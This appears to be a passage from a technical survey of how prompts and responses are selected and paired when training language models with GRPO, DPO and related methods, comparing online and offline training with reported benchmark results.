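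Writing out the weights also makes it possible to replace part of a method. Yan and colleagues wanted to train a small math model with GRPO on many problems that had only final answers, and also on 128 problems with worked solutions. For the 128, they used a form of DPO that treats the worked solution as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The two losses produced gradients of very different sizes, and balancing them took a lot of tuning. Separating DPO's update by response showed why a substitution could work. The positive weight on the worked solution amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a variable strength. The negative weight on the model's own attempt amounts to REINFORCE with a negative reward, a comparison that holds here because the attempt comes from a recent copy of the policy. Yan and colleagues kept the supervised part and replaced the REINFORCE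 part with a GRPO loss, so that both sets of problems used the same kind of token-level update.

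## Choosing the prompts

Choosing prompts looks like data preparation, but it changes the update in the same way as changing the gradient weights. Let $g_x$ be the average update that prompt $x$ produces. If a selection rule draws prompts with probability $q(x)$ instead of their original probability $\mathcal{D}(x)$, the whole update becomes

$$\sum_x q(x)\, g_x = \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\, c(x)\, g_x, \qquad c(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\mathcal{D}(x)}$$

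The rule for choosing prompts multiplies every gradient weight for prompt $x$ by a factor $c(x)$. Dropping a prompt sets $c(x)$ to 0, and drawing it three times as often sets $c(x)$ to 3. *RAGEN-2* (2026) defines filters this way, as a mask of 0 or 1 on each sample's loss. Dividing the loss by the number of samples kept, instead of the number drawn, only rescales the gradient.

A developer can also draw prompts or responses unevenly and then divide the weights by $c$ to restore the original average, though no correction can recover prompts with $c(x) = 0$, because they are never drawn. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) applies this kind of correction after sampling responses at unequal rates to save compute.

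### Where prompts come from

Choosing the pool of prompts is separate from selecting prompts from it at each step. Some pools consist of problems that people wrote for another purpose. DeepScaleR, a common training set for mathematics, collects past competition problems. *DAPO* (2025) used a language model to rewrite such problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can check with fewer errors.

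Other pools come from the logs of deployed systems. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) started with over 250,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Removing the non-English prompts and about 70,000 near-identical requests for image descriptions left 190,000. The logs include whatever users typed, including fragments and nonsense, and GPT-4 Turbo rated 32% of a sample of 20,000 prompts as low quality.

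A model can also write the prompts. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B eight random WildChat prompts at a time and asked it to write a similar one. They then trained the model with DPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on 20,000 of these synthetic prompts gave a length-adjusted win rate of 49.1%, compared with 48.4% for 20,000 real ones. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) generates new prompts throughout training by modifying old ones, and uses reward signals to prioritize prompts.

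Sampling prompts uniformly from a pool weights each task by its share of the pool, whether or not anyone chose those shares deliberately. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, labelled the prompts in several public preference datasets by task. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6% of the general datasets.

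### When every response gets the same reward

Many methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and use each response's reward minus the group average as its weight. If all the rewards are equal, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Suppose a checker marks each response right or wrong, and the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$. With $G$ independent responses, the chance that all of them agree is

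$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all are right, and the second is the chance that all are wrong.

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ | $G = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

This happens often in real datasets. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an untrained Qwen3-1.7B answer each of 37,970 DeepScaleR problems eight times. The answers were all correct or all incorrect on 51.4% of the problems. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and got 44% for groups of eight.

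Larger groups help mainly on prompts with very high or very low success rates. Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group GRPO needs for its average update to reach 95% of its size with an unlimited group. A prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. Using the same group size for every prompt therefore samples more responses than necessary for some prompts and too few for others.

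Preference pairs have the same problem, because two responses with equal scores do not form a pair. With a right-or-wrong checker, two responses tie with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 82% at $p = 0.9$ and 50% at $p = 0.5$. If the developer samples $N$ responses and pairs the best with the worst, the prompt yields no pair only when all $N$ tie, which happens with probability $p^N + (1-p)^N$. Reward models give decimal scores that almost never tie, so nearly every prompt yields a pair. But when the scores are close, the label may reflect only the reward model's errors.

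### Fixed and adaptive curricula

Many selection rules use difficulty, because uninformative prompts are mostly very easy or very hard. The simplest rules filter the pool once, for example by removing problems that the starting model solves at most 10% or at least 90% of the time. A fixed curriculum instead raises the difficulty on a schedule, for example linearly from the easiest problems at the first step to the hardest at the last. Neither approach adjusts to how quickly the policy learns.

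Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, proposed AdaRFT, which moves a target difficulty $T$ up or down according to recent results. They first had a 7B model attempt each problem 128 times and used the percentage of failures as the problem's difficulty, from 0 to 100. Each training step uses the 1,024 problems closest to $T$, then updates the target:

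$$T' = \mathrm{clip}\big(T + \eta \tanh(\alpha(\bar{r} - \rho)),\; d_{\min},\; d_{\max}\big)$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the batch's average reward (the share of correct responses) and $\rho$ is the success rate the developer wants. The function $\tanh$ limits each change in $T$ to $\eta$ points, and clipping keeps $T$ within the range of difficulties in the data. Shi and colleagues set $\eta = 50$, $\alpha = 2$ and $\rho = 0.5$. With these settings, the target rises by 19 points if the policy solves 70% of a batch and falls by 27 if it solves 20%.

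Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B reached an average accuracy of 41.1% on six benchmarks after training with AdaRFT on 10,000 problems spread evenly over the range of difficulty. It reached 37.2% with ordinary PPO, 37.9% with PPO without the easiest and hardest problems, and 37.3% with PPO on a fixed curriculum. Qwen 2.5 7B reached 46.9% with AdaRFT and between 44.3% and 44.7% with the three versions of PPO. On a dataset of mostly easy problems, AdaRFT's lead over ordinary PPO was less than one point for both models. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

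Targets of 0.2 and 0.8 gave lower accuracy than 0.5. This might be expected because the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, $p(1-p)$, is largest at $p = 0.5$. Shi and colleagues use this as an intuition and say it does not prove that learning is fastest there.

The reported reductions in training time, up to a factor of two, don't include the computation needed to measure difficulty. At 128 attempts per problem, scoring 10,000 problems takes 1.28 million responses. Using 64 attempts would have given estimates within five percentage points of the 128-attempt estimates over 90% of the time. Difficulty ratings from GPT-4o also worked, though less well than measured success rates.

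### Discarding groups after sampling

A developer can also generate the responses first and discard prompts whose responses all get the same reward, instead of estimating difficulty in advance. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, calls this "dynamic sampling". It draws more prompts than it needs, drops those whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose training also filters out groups with no gradient and keeps sampling to maintain the batch size. SRPO, another method that Wang and colleagues cover, drops prompts whose responses are all correct but keeps those whose responses are all wrong, because the policy may learn to solve them later.

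Without the refill, dropping these groups would do very little, since their weights are already zero. The refill replaces them with groups that have a gradient, drawn from the same prompts and the same policy. Leaving aside length normalisation, the average update therefore grows but keeps its direction. If half the groups had been uninformative, it doubles. Most optimisers rescale the gradient, so with them the larger size changes little, and the main benefit is a less noisy update.

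*Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that dynamic sampling is biased against correct answers to hard prompts, but in its example, with $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, the filter leaves the balance between the contributions of correct and wrong answers unchanged. The paper shows that the average weight of a wrong answer is 1.92 times as large in the groups that the filter keeps, while that of a correct answer hardly changes. However, wrong answers also fall from 90% to 82% of the total, and correct ones rise from 10% to 18%. When frequency is multiplied by average weight, both contributions grow by a factor of 1.76. Gan and colleagues also doubled the weight of correct answers in groups where fewer than half were correct, and average accuracy rose by about 5% over the best existing method they tested. This result supports using the larger weight, but it does not show that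 the filter had introduced a bias.

The evidence on whether dynamic sampling is worth the extra computation is mixed. In *DAPO*, it was the last of five changes to GRPO and raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five. Because the changes were added one after another, some of that gain may depend on the earlier four. *Cost-Aware Learning* reports an average accuracy of 70.6% with dynamic sampling and 71.2% without it for a 1.5B model. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training without dynamic sampling did better after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove the correct responses and leave the inferior ones, but this does not fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or drops whole groups of responses.

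In the same comparison, each training step took more than 25% longer. *DAPO* argues that extra sampling need not slow training, because a batch usually waits for its few longest responses anyway, but the extra responses still require computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for Chinese schools, found that filling a batch could take three to nine times as many samples. Some of these samples belonged to usable groups that did not fit in the batch, so the training procedure saved them for the next one.

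### Predicting which prompts will be informative

Recent samplers are designed to avoid this waste by predicting, before generating anything, which prompts will give mixed results. Koyluoglu's sampler sorts the pool into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it keeps an estimate, with uncertainty, of how much the rewards within a group currently vary. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks a prompt from the bin with the highest value. The uncertainty of an unused bin grows over time, so the sampler eventually tries it again, because problems that are impossible early in training may be solvable later.

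Koyluoglu compared this sampler with uniform sampling in ten batch configurations, with two runs per setting and a separately tuned learning rate for each method. The untrained model solved 37.5% of held-out problems. The best result was 41.6% with uniform sampling and 42.9% with the adaptive sampler. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many responses to match the adaptive sampler's accuracy. Selecting prompts once before training gave half to two thirds of the adaptive sampler's gain, so a developer with a small budget may get much of the benefit that way.

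Other samplers keep a separate estimate for every prompt. In Koyluoglu's runs, each prompt came up between 0.03 and 0.21 times on average, so training would rarely have updated such estimates. These samplers suit small pools that training passes over many times.

### Selecting prompts for preference data

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program can mark an answer right or wrong. The success rate $p$ has no exact counterpart for a request such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding". Reward models give decimal scores, so a filter for equal rewards would remove almost nothing, even when the responses are equally good. Koyluoglu's sampler also reduced the number of responses needed on an agent task with graded rewards, but those scores did not come from human preferences. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether AdaRFT and dynamic sampling have the same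 benefits when training on preferences.

When people provide the labels, annotation is scarce, and active selection means choosing which prompts to send them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the predicted chance of preferring one response is $q$, the information a label gives about the difference in rewards is proportional to $q(1-q)$. A comparison predicted at 50% therefore gives almost three times as much information as one predicted at 90%. However, a prediction of 50% can mean either that the reward model has not learned the difference or that people see none. More labels help only in the first case, because in the second people choose more or less at random. Wu, He and Cao address a related problem with DOTA, a framework that chooses which preference data to generate and label when a method such as DPO trains on new responses.

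Developers can also use the responses to judge the prompt. Yu and colleagues reasoned that an unclear prompt produces responses that vary widely and include some very bad ones. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), samples 64 responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. It keeps a prompt only if it passes three tests:

- The rejected response scores above the median for rejected responses.
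- The rejected response is longer than the median.
- The gap between the two scores is below the median.

These tests reduced 20,000 WildChat prompts to 4,538. DPO on the smaller set raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.4% to 57.8%. For Llama 3.3 70B, filtering 40,000 prompts to 17,725 raised the win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%. Having a 405B model judge the prompts alone did not help on this benchmark. RIP also worked on HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses.

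*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) improves prompts by rewriting them. It suggests that better prompts may help because they raise the quality of the rejected response and so narrow the gap within each pair. DPO gives a pair little weight once the policy has learned a wide gap between the two responses.

### Hard examples in DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that training works better on easy pairs than on hard ones, even though a model may learn little from pairs with wide gaps. They split a preference dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to compute the DPO loss on the half it had not seen. They did this for three splits, averaged each pair's losses, and counted pairs with a high average as difficult. On the UltraFeedback dataset, training on only the easiest half raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted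 win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1%, and Llama 3 8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%.

They also tested several explanations for the decline. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent it, so mislabelling was probably not the main cause. Changing the learning rate did not help either, and presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them. On another dataset, the best share of data to keep was 64% for a 3B model and 81% for a 14B model, which suggests that the difficult pairs were beyond the smaller model's ability. Models trained on the selected data tended to give longer responses, and they tested the idea only with DPO.

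Difficult pairs could do harm through DPO's gradient weight, which is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. As the policy learns the easy pairs, their weights shrink, and the pairs it still gets wrong make up a growing share of the update.

Other papers recommend different selection rules. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs with small gaps in implicit reward and reports better results than five other selection methods using only 10% of the data. *Less is More* selects pairs with large margins to reduce the effect of noisy labels. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, describes the findings on this question as contradictory.

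| Source | How it measures a pair | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss under models trained on other pairs | Low loss |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* | Gap in implicit reward | Small gap |
| *Less is More* | Margins from several reward sources combined | Large margin |
| Yu and colleagues | Reward gap, and the rejected response's score and length | Small gap with a good rejected response |

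Some of the disagreement arises because "hard" can describe two kinds of pairs. When the gap is small, the model rates the two responses about equally, but when the loss is high, it confidently prefers the rejected one. Training could benefit from the first kind of pair and suffer from the second. The origin of the pairs may matter too. The best and worst of 64 responses usually differ in quality even when their gap is below the median, whereas a small gap in a public dataset may reflect a labeling error. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels in four such datasets. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that a pair's value depends on the model being trained, so a list of good pairs for one model may not suit another.

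### Prompts that selection removes

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for narrowing training to prompts of medium difficulty, since hard prompts rarely produce a mixed group. But an all-wrong group has no effect in plain GRPO either. If the weights are rewards minus the group average, a prompt's average update is $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of its success rate, whatever that rate is, though GRPO's further division by the group's standard deviation changes this. A hard prompt thus gives rare but large updates. At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, about one group in 13 is mixed, so a short run may never get a useful one. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore samples more responses to hard prompts.

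Samplers that favour prompts of medium difficulty change the training objective. Suppose a sampler draws each prompt in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's current success rate on that prompt. Up to a common factor, each prompt then contributes the gradient of $p^2/2 - p^3/3$ to the average update, instead of the gradient of $p$. Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% adds less than a fifth as much to this objective as raising it from 45% to 55%. This may be a good use of a limited budget, but the run no longer maximises average accuracy over the original pool.

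Rare safety failures are especially easy to miss. If a policy responds safely to a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, all eight responses in a group will be safe 99.2% of the time. A filter that removes every prompt with a success rate above 90% would drop this prompt, although the remaining failures may be the ones the developer most needs to correct.

Filters can also remove unsafe prompts unintentionally. Yu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined it on safety grounds in any of three attempts. Filtering reduced the share of unsafe prompts in their WildChat data from 12.27% to zero, because rejected responses to such prompts tend to be short and score poorly. They present this as an advantage, but they ran no safety evaluations. Without dangerous requests in its training data, a model gets no direct training in refusing them. The Olmo 3 developers, by contrast,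 deliberately removed prompts tagged as unsafe from the chat data. Developers can detect unintended losses by comparing each category's share of the prompts before and after filtering, and they can exempt the categories they need to keep.

A filter meant to remove only uninformative groups can still discard a gradient. DAPO drops groups based on correctness alone, but its reward also penalizes very long responses. If all eight responses in a group are correct and one is too long, their rewards differ and training on the group would push the policy toward shorter responses, but the filter drops it. A KL penalty creates a similar problem when it is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, because a group with equal rewards still has a gradient from the penalty. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this doesn't affect it, but adding its filter to a run with a KL penalty also removes that penalty on every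 prompt the filter drops.

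## Sampling the responses and forming pairs

After choosing the prompts, a developer has to decide which model will write the responses, which responses to keep, and how to pair them.

### Sources of responses

Using a public dataset such as UltraFeedback takes the least compute, because various models have already written the responses and a judge has compared them. A developer who wants responses closer to the policy's own can sample them once from the starting checkpoint. This dataset is still offline, but at the first training step it matches what the policy would write. A stronger model can supply better responses, though the policy might rarely produce such text. Replay reuses responses from earlier in training, which reduces sampling but leaves part of each batch out of date. Having the current policy write new responses at every step takes the most compute.

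Methods such as PPO can use importance ratios to correct for a moderate mismatch between the sampling model and the policy. DPO makes no such correction, since its loss can be computed on pairs from any source. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage of DPO, but add that no theory guarantees that a lower DPO loss means a higher expected reward.

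Sampling settings can also make even responses from the current checkpoint slightly off-policy. For example, a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If a policy gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, sampling at temperature 0.8 produces them with probabilities of 0.54, 0.29 and 0.17.

### Coverage

The policy can learn from an update only about responses in the data. Suppose the data for the question about Australia's capital contain one pair, in which "I don't know" is preferred to "Sydney". In the toy model from the background section, a step with weights of +1 and −1 lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.50 to 0.18 and raises that of "I don't know" from 0.20 to 0.53. The probability of "Canberra", the correct answer, goes from 0.30 to 0.29. Further steps on this pair would make the policy more likely to answer "I don't know" without raising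 the probability of the correct answer.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, turn this observation into a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response cannot occur in the data. Taken literally, the theorem is too strong. The probability of "Canberra" changed slightly because probabilities sum to one, and in a real network a missing response's probability can also change because it shares parameters with other responses. In the toy model, the score behind each missing response stays fixed, so the relative odds of any two missing responses do too. The practical point still holds, because nothing in the loss specifically raises the probability of a good missing response.

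Gaps in coverage can also lead the policy to produce bad responses. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on stored responses, so it has no direct control over the probability of other responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage than online RLHF for this reason. Online RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so a strange response that becomes common will appear in the samples and incur the penalty.

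Sampling from the policy mostly produces responses that it is already likely to give. A response with a probability of 1%, for example, is usually missing from a group of eight. If the policy has practically no chance of solving a problem, a person or a stronger model has to supply the solution.

### Online and offline training compared

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues made an early comparison of offline and online rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a 1.3B mathematics model. They found little difference early in training, when the policy was still close to the starting model, but later the online version was clearly ahead on both benchmarks. This fits the earlier analysis of the two updates, because the offline version only imitates the starting model's correct answers.

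Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) carried out the most thorough early study of preference data, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement, and used it to relabel four public datasets. Offline training fitted a policy directly to the relabelled pairs. Online training fitted a smaller preference model to the same pairs, then used it to judge new samples from the policy. Both used the IPO loss and policies with 770 million parameters, so they differed mainly in where the responses came from.

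Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance to improve and to exploit errors. Online training generally won more often at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the offline runs were tuned over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths while the online runs used one fixed setting. The advantage was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of chatbot comparisons.

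They then tested possible explanations for the gap:

- **Coverage.** They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order, and trained a new policy on the result. It had seen exactly the same responses as the online policy, yet on most datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the responses need not be perfectly up to date.
- **Quality.** They generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy, which wrote much better text than the original data contained. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly.
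- **Classification accuracy.** Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which response in a stored pair was preferred, but this accuracy hardly correlated with the quality of the text they wrote.
- **Model size.** Larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap slowly without closing it.

Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting model was the only change that consistently helped offline training. An online run also begins with responses from this model, so the first offline updates resemble online ones.

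These were small models by later standards. Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the sampling model received the policy's latest parameters. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses. In online DPO, they updated the sampling model after every training step, and in "semi-online" DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained with fully online GRPO. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the responses to WildChat requests.

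| Method | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

GPT-4-1106 judged the responses for the AlpacaEval column, which adjusts for length, and GPT-4o judged those for the Arena-Hard column. On mathematics, all the methods that refreshed their responses scored within two points of one another, about the size of the sampling error. They scored about four to five points above offline DPO. Their lead over offline DPO was larger on the two chat benchmarks in nearly every case. Online DPO beat GRPO on one chat benchmark and lost to it on the other, so the table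 gives no clear reason to prefer either loss.

The offline responses in this experiment came from the starting model, so they were as close to the policy as offline data can be. The gap therefore shows how much performance is lost by never refreshing the responses, and is little evidence about data from other models. The win rates may also overstate the benefit of online training, because the reward model favoured long responses and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues did, however, choose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward.

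Semi-online training also lets many machines generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update, because the sampling model stays fixed between refreshes. How long it can safely stay fixed depends on the task. Refreshing it every 100 steps worked on mathematics but was too unstable on chat with the settings used there. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps, so refreshing every 100 steps meant training on the same responses about three times.

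Fresh responses may also help a model keep its existing abilities. *RL's Razor* reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both reach the same accuracy on a new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many policies can solve a given task, and training on the policy's own responses favours those close to the starting model.

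### An explanation for the online advantage

The advantage of online methods is puzzling because the reward model is trained on the same human labels that DPO uses directly. Sampling more responses and scoring them with that model adds no new information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, online training with the reward model and DPO lead to the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

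They then looked for the gap in a controlled experiment, training Pythia models to summarise posts. Offline and online training both used the DPO loss, with the same hyperparameters. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring summaries formed the pair. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO in GPT-4o's evaluations. It also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

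Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of preferences. Online training then looks only for policies that do well under that rule, whereas offline training has to find a good policy among all those that fit the data. DPO's implicit reward could in principle express the same rule, but the policy has to learn how each token affects everything that may follow, which is harder than scoring a finished response when data is limited.

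Several of their results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies of the same size did. Reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries. Nearly tripling the online data by adding new prompts barely helped, so the benefit probably did not come from the number of samples.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. In one test, the policy wrote two-word summaries, so writing took little planning. An extra round of online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge has to know that summary to score a response, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test.

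Both results match the prediction, but they could have other explanations. A reward model that is not given the human summary will probably predict ROUGE-L poorly, and poor labels would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory. Two-word summaries may also leave little room for improvement. The explanation has passed more tests than the alternatives, but all of these tests concern summarisation.

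### Where off-policy data does as well

Even in Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline training on the shuffled online data came close to online training in one exception, Chat Arena. When they replaced the IPO loss with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response, ordinary offline training did as well as online training, and slightly better at large KL divergences. They also cite Tajwar and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from online sampling when the offline data already contained the highest-reward responses.

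Sampling new responses for only one side of the pair may also add little. Pan and colleagues kept high-quality preferred responses fixed and sampled each rejected response from the current policy. When $\beta$ is small, DPO's weights are all close to $+\beta/2$ for preferred responses and $-\beta/2$ for rejected ones. The average log-probability gradient over the policy's own responses is zero, so the rejected responses contribute almost nothing on average. The update is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model.

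Their experimental results matched this calculation. They trained the Tülu 3 8B supervised model further, using either this kind of online DPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred responses. On UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO reached an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2 prompts, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%, respectively. A developer who already has excellent demonstrations may therefore gain little by sampling new rejected responses at every step.

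A small share of on-policy responses can still improve an offline dataset. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of a high-quality dataset with responses from the policy, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% gave 39.2%. With a low-quality dataset, replacing 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. However, the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points with the high-quality data. They tried no larger shares because earlier work had found that too much on-policy data could make DPO unstable.

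### Repeated rounds of DPO

Iterative DPO lies between offline and online training. In each round, the current checkpoint generates several responses to every prompt, a judge scores them, and the developer forms pairs and trains on all the pairs with DPO. The resulting checkpoint generates the responses for the next round. Iterative DPO usually refreshes its responses much less often than the semi-online runs above.

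The developer also has to choose a reference model for each round. Keeping the original one limits the total drift, while replacing it with the latest checkpoint limits only the drift within a round. If every round reached its optimum $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\, e^{r/\beta}$ under the same reward, then after $T$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

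Three rounds with $\beta = 0.3$ would thus allow as much movement as one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Real rounds stop well before their optimum, but the calculation shows how a seemingly strong penalty can become weak over several rounds. A fixed reference also has risks. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, online DPO with a fixed reference was more likely to collapse to very short responses, and the reward fell as the responses got shorter.

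Self-rewarding language models (Yuan et al., 2024) use the policy as its own judge. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, then scores each one against a rubric. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. The trained model both writes and scores the answers in the next round, so the judge can improve along with the policy. However, its errors can also reinforce themselves. If the model overrates confident answers, training will make its answers more confident, and that same model will then be the next judge. Developers can detect this by comparing a sample of its scores with labels from people or from an unrelated judge.

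### Rejection sampling towards the optimum

Statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO), by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, changes which responses enter the pairs. DPO fits a formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so they argue that the pairs should come from $\pi^*$ as well. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but we can sample from the reference model and discard some of the responses. Since $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, the correct probability of keeping a response is

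$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response to the prompt. In the toy example, the rewards are 0 for "Sydney", 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "I don't know". With $\beta = 1$, RSO keeps every "Canberra", 37% of the "I don't know" responses and 14% of the "Sydney" responses. Among the responses it keeps, the three have shares of 0.17 for "I don't know", 0.68 for "Canberra" and 0.15 for "Sydney", which are exactly their probabilities under the optimum calculated earlier.

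A smaller $\beta$ makes the procedure more selective. It accepts nearly every response when $\beta$ is very large, so the data look like the reference model's output, but only the highest-scoring responses when $\beta$ is very small. In practice, $r_{\max}$ is the best reward among the sampled candidates, so the result is approximate. RSO then draws pairs from the accepted responses and labels them with the reward model.

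Lanchantin and colleagues describe RSO as closer to online DPO than training on a fixed dataset, but not fully online. The responses still come from the starting model, so RSO can make that model's rare good responses more common in the data, but it cannot find responses the model never writes. It also relies on the reward model twice, first to select the responses and then to label them.

### Best against worst

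The usual way to form a pair is to sample several responses, then label the one with the highest reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. This produces a large reward gap, so the label is probably right. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether more samples give better pairs, using two Llama 3 8B models and two Mistral 7B models and sampling between 5 and 200 responses per prompt. Results did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew, and for some models they became worse.

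To find out why, they took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of the mean. They trained each model with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings of these points. The best results usually came from a preferred response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu - 2\sigma$. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this pairing gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2%, about three percentage points higher than pairing the maximum with the minimum. A preferred response near $\mu + 2\sigma$ with a rejected one near $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%.

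The worst of 200 responses may be a poor choice because it is often obviously broken, for instance cut off or off topic. The policy would rarely write such a response, and it learns little from telling it apart from a good one. Training on best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but not the best policies, which supports this reading.

Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, the rule that motivated the method, but for normally distributed rewards it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Results with this method generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, though more slowly towards the end.

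The gain is modest for the extra computation required. With 400 samples per prompt, the recipe reached a win rate of 49.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 42.0% for best against worst. But the published result for best against worst with only five samples per prompt was 48.2%. For 40,000 prompts, five samples each means generating and scoring 200,000 responses, while 400 samples each means 16 million. Developers with limited computation could reasonably stay with five samples per prompt.

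When a checker marks responses only as right or wrong, there is no single best or worst response, so Lanchantin and colleagues paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. They also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and averaging the DPO losses, which used all the samples but hardly changed the results.

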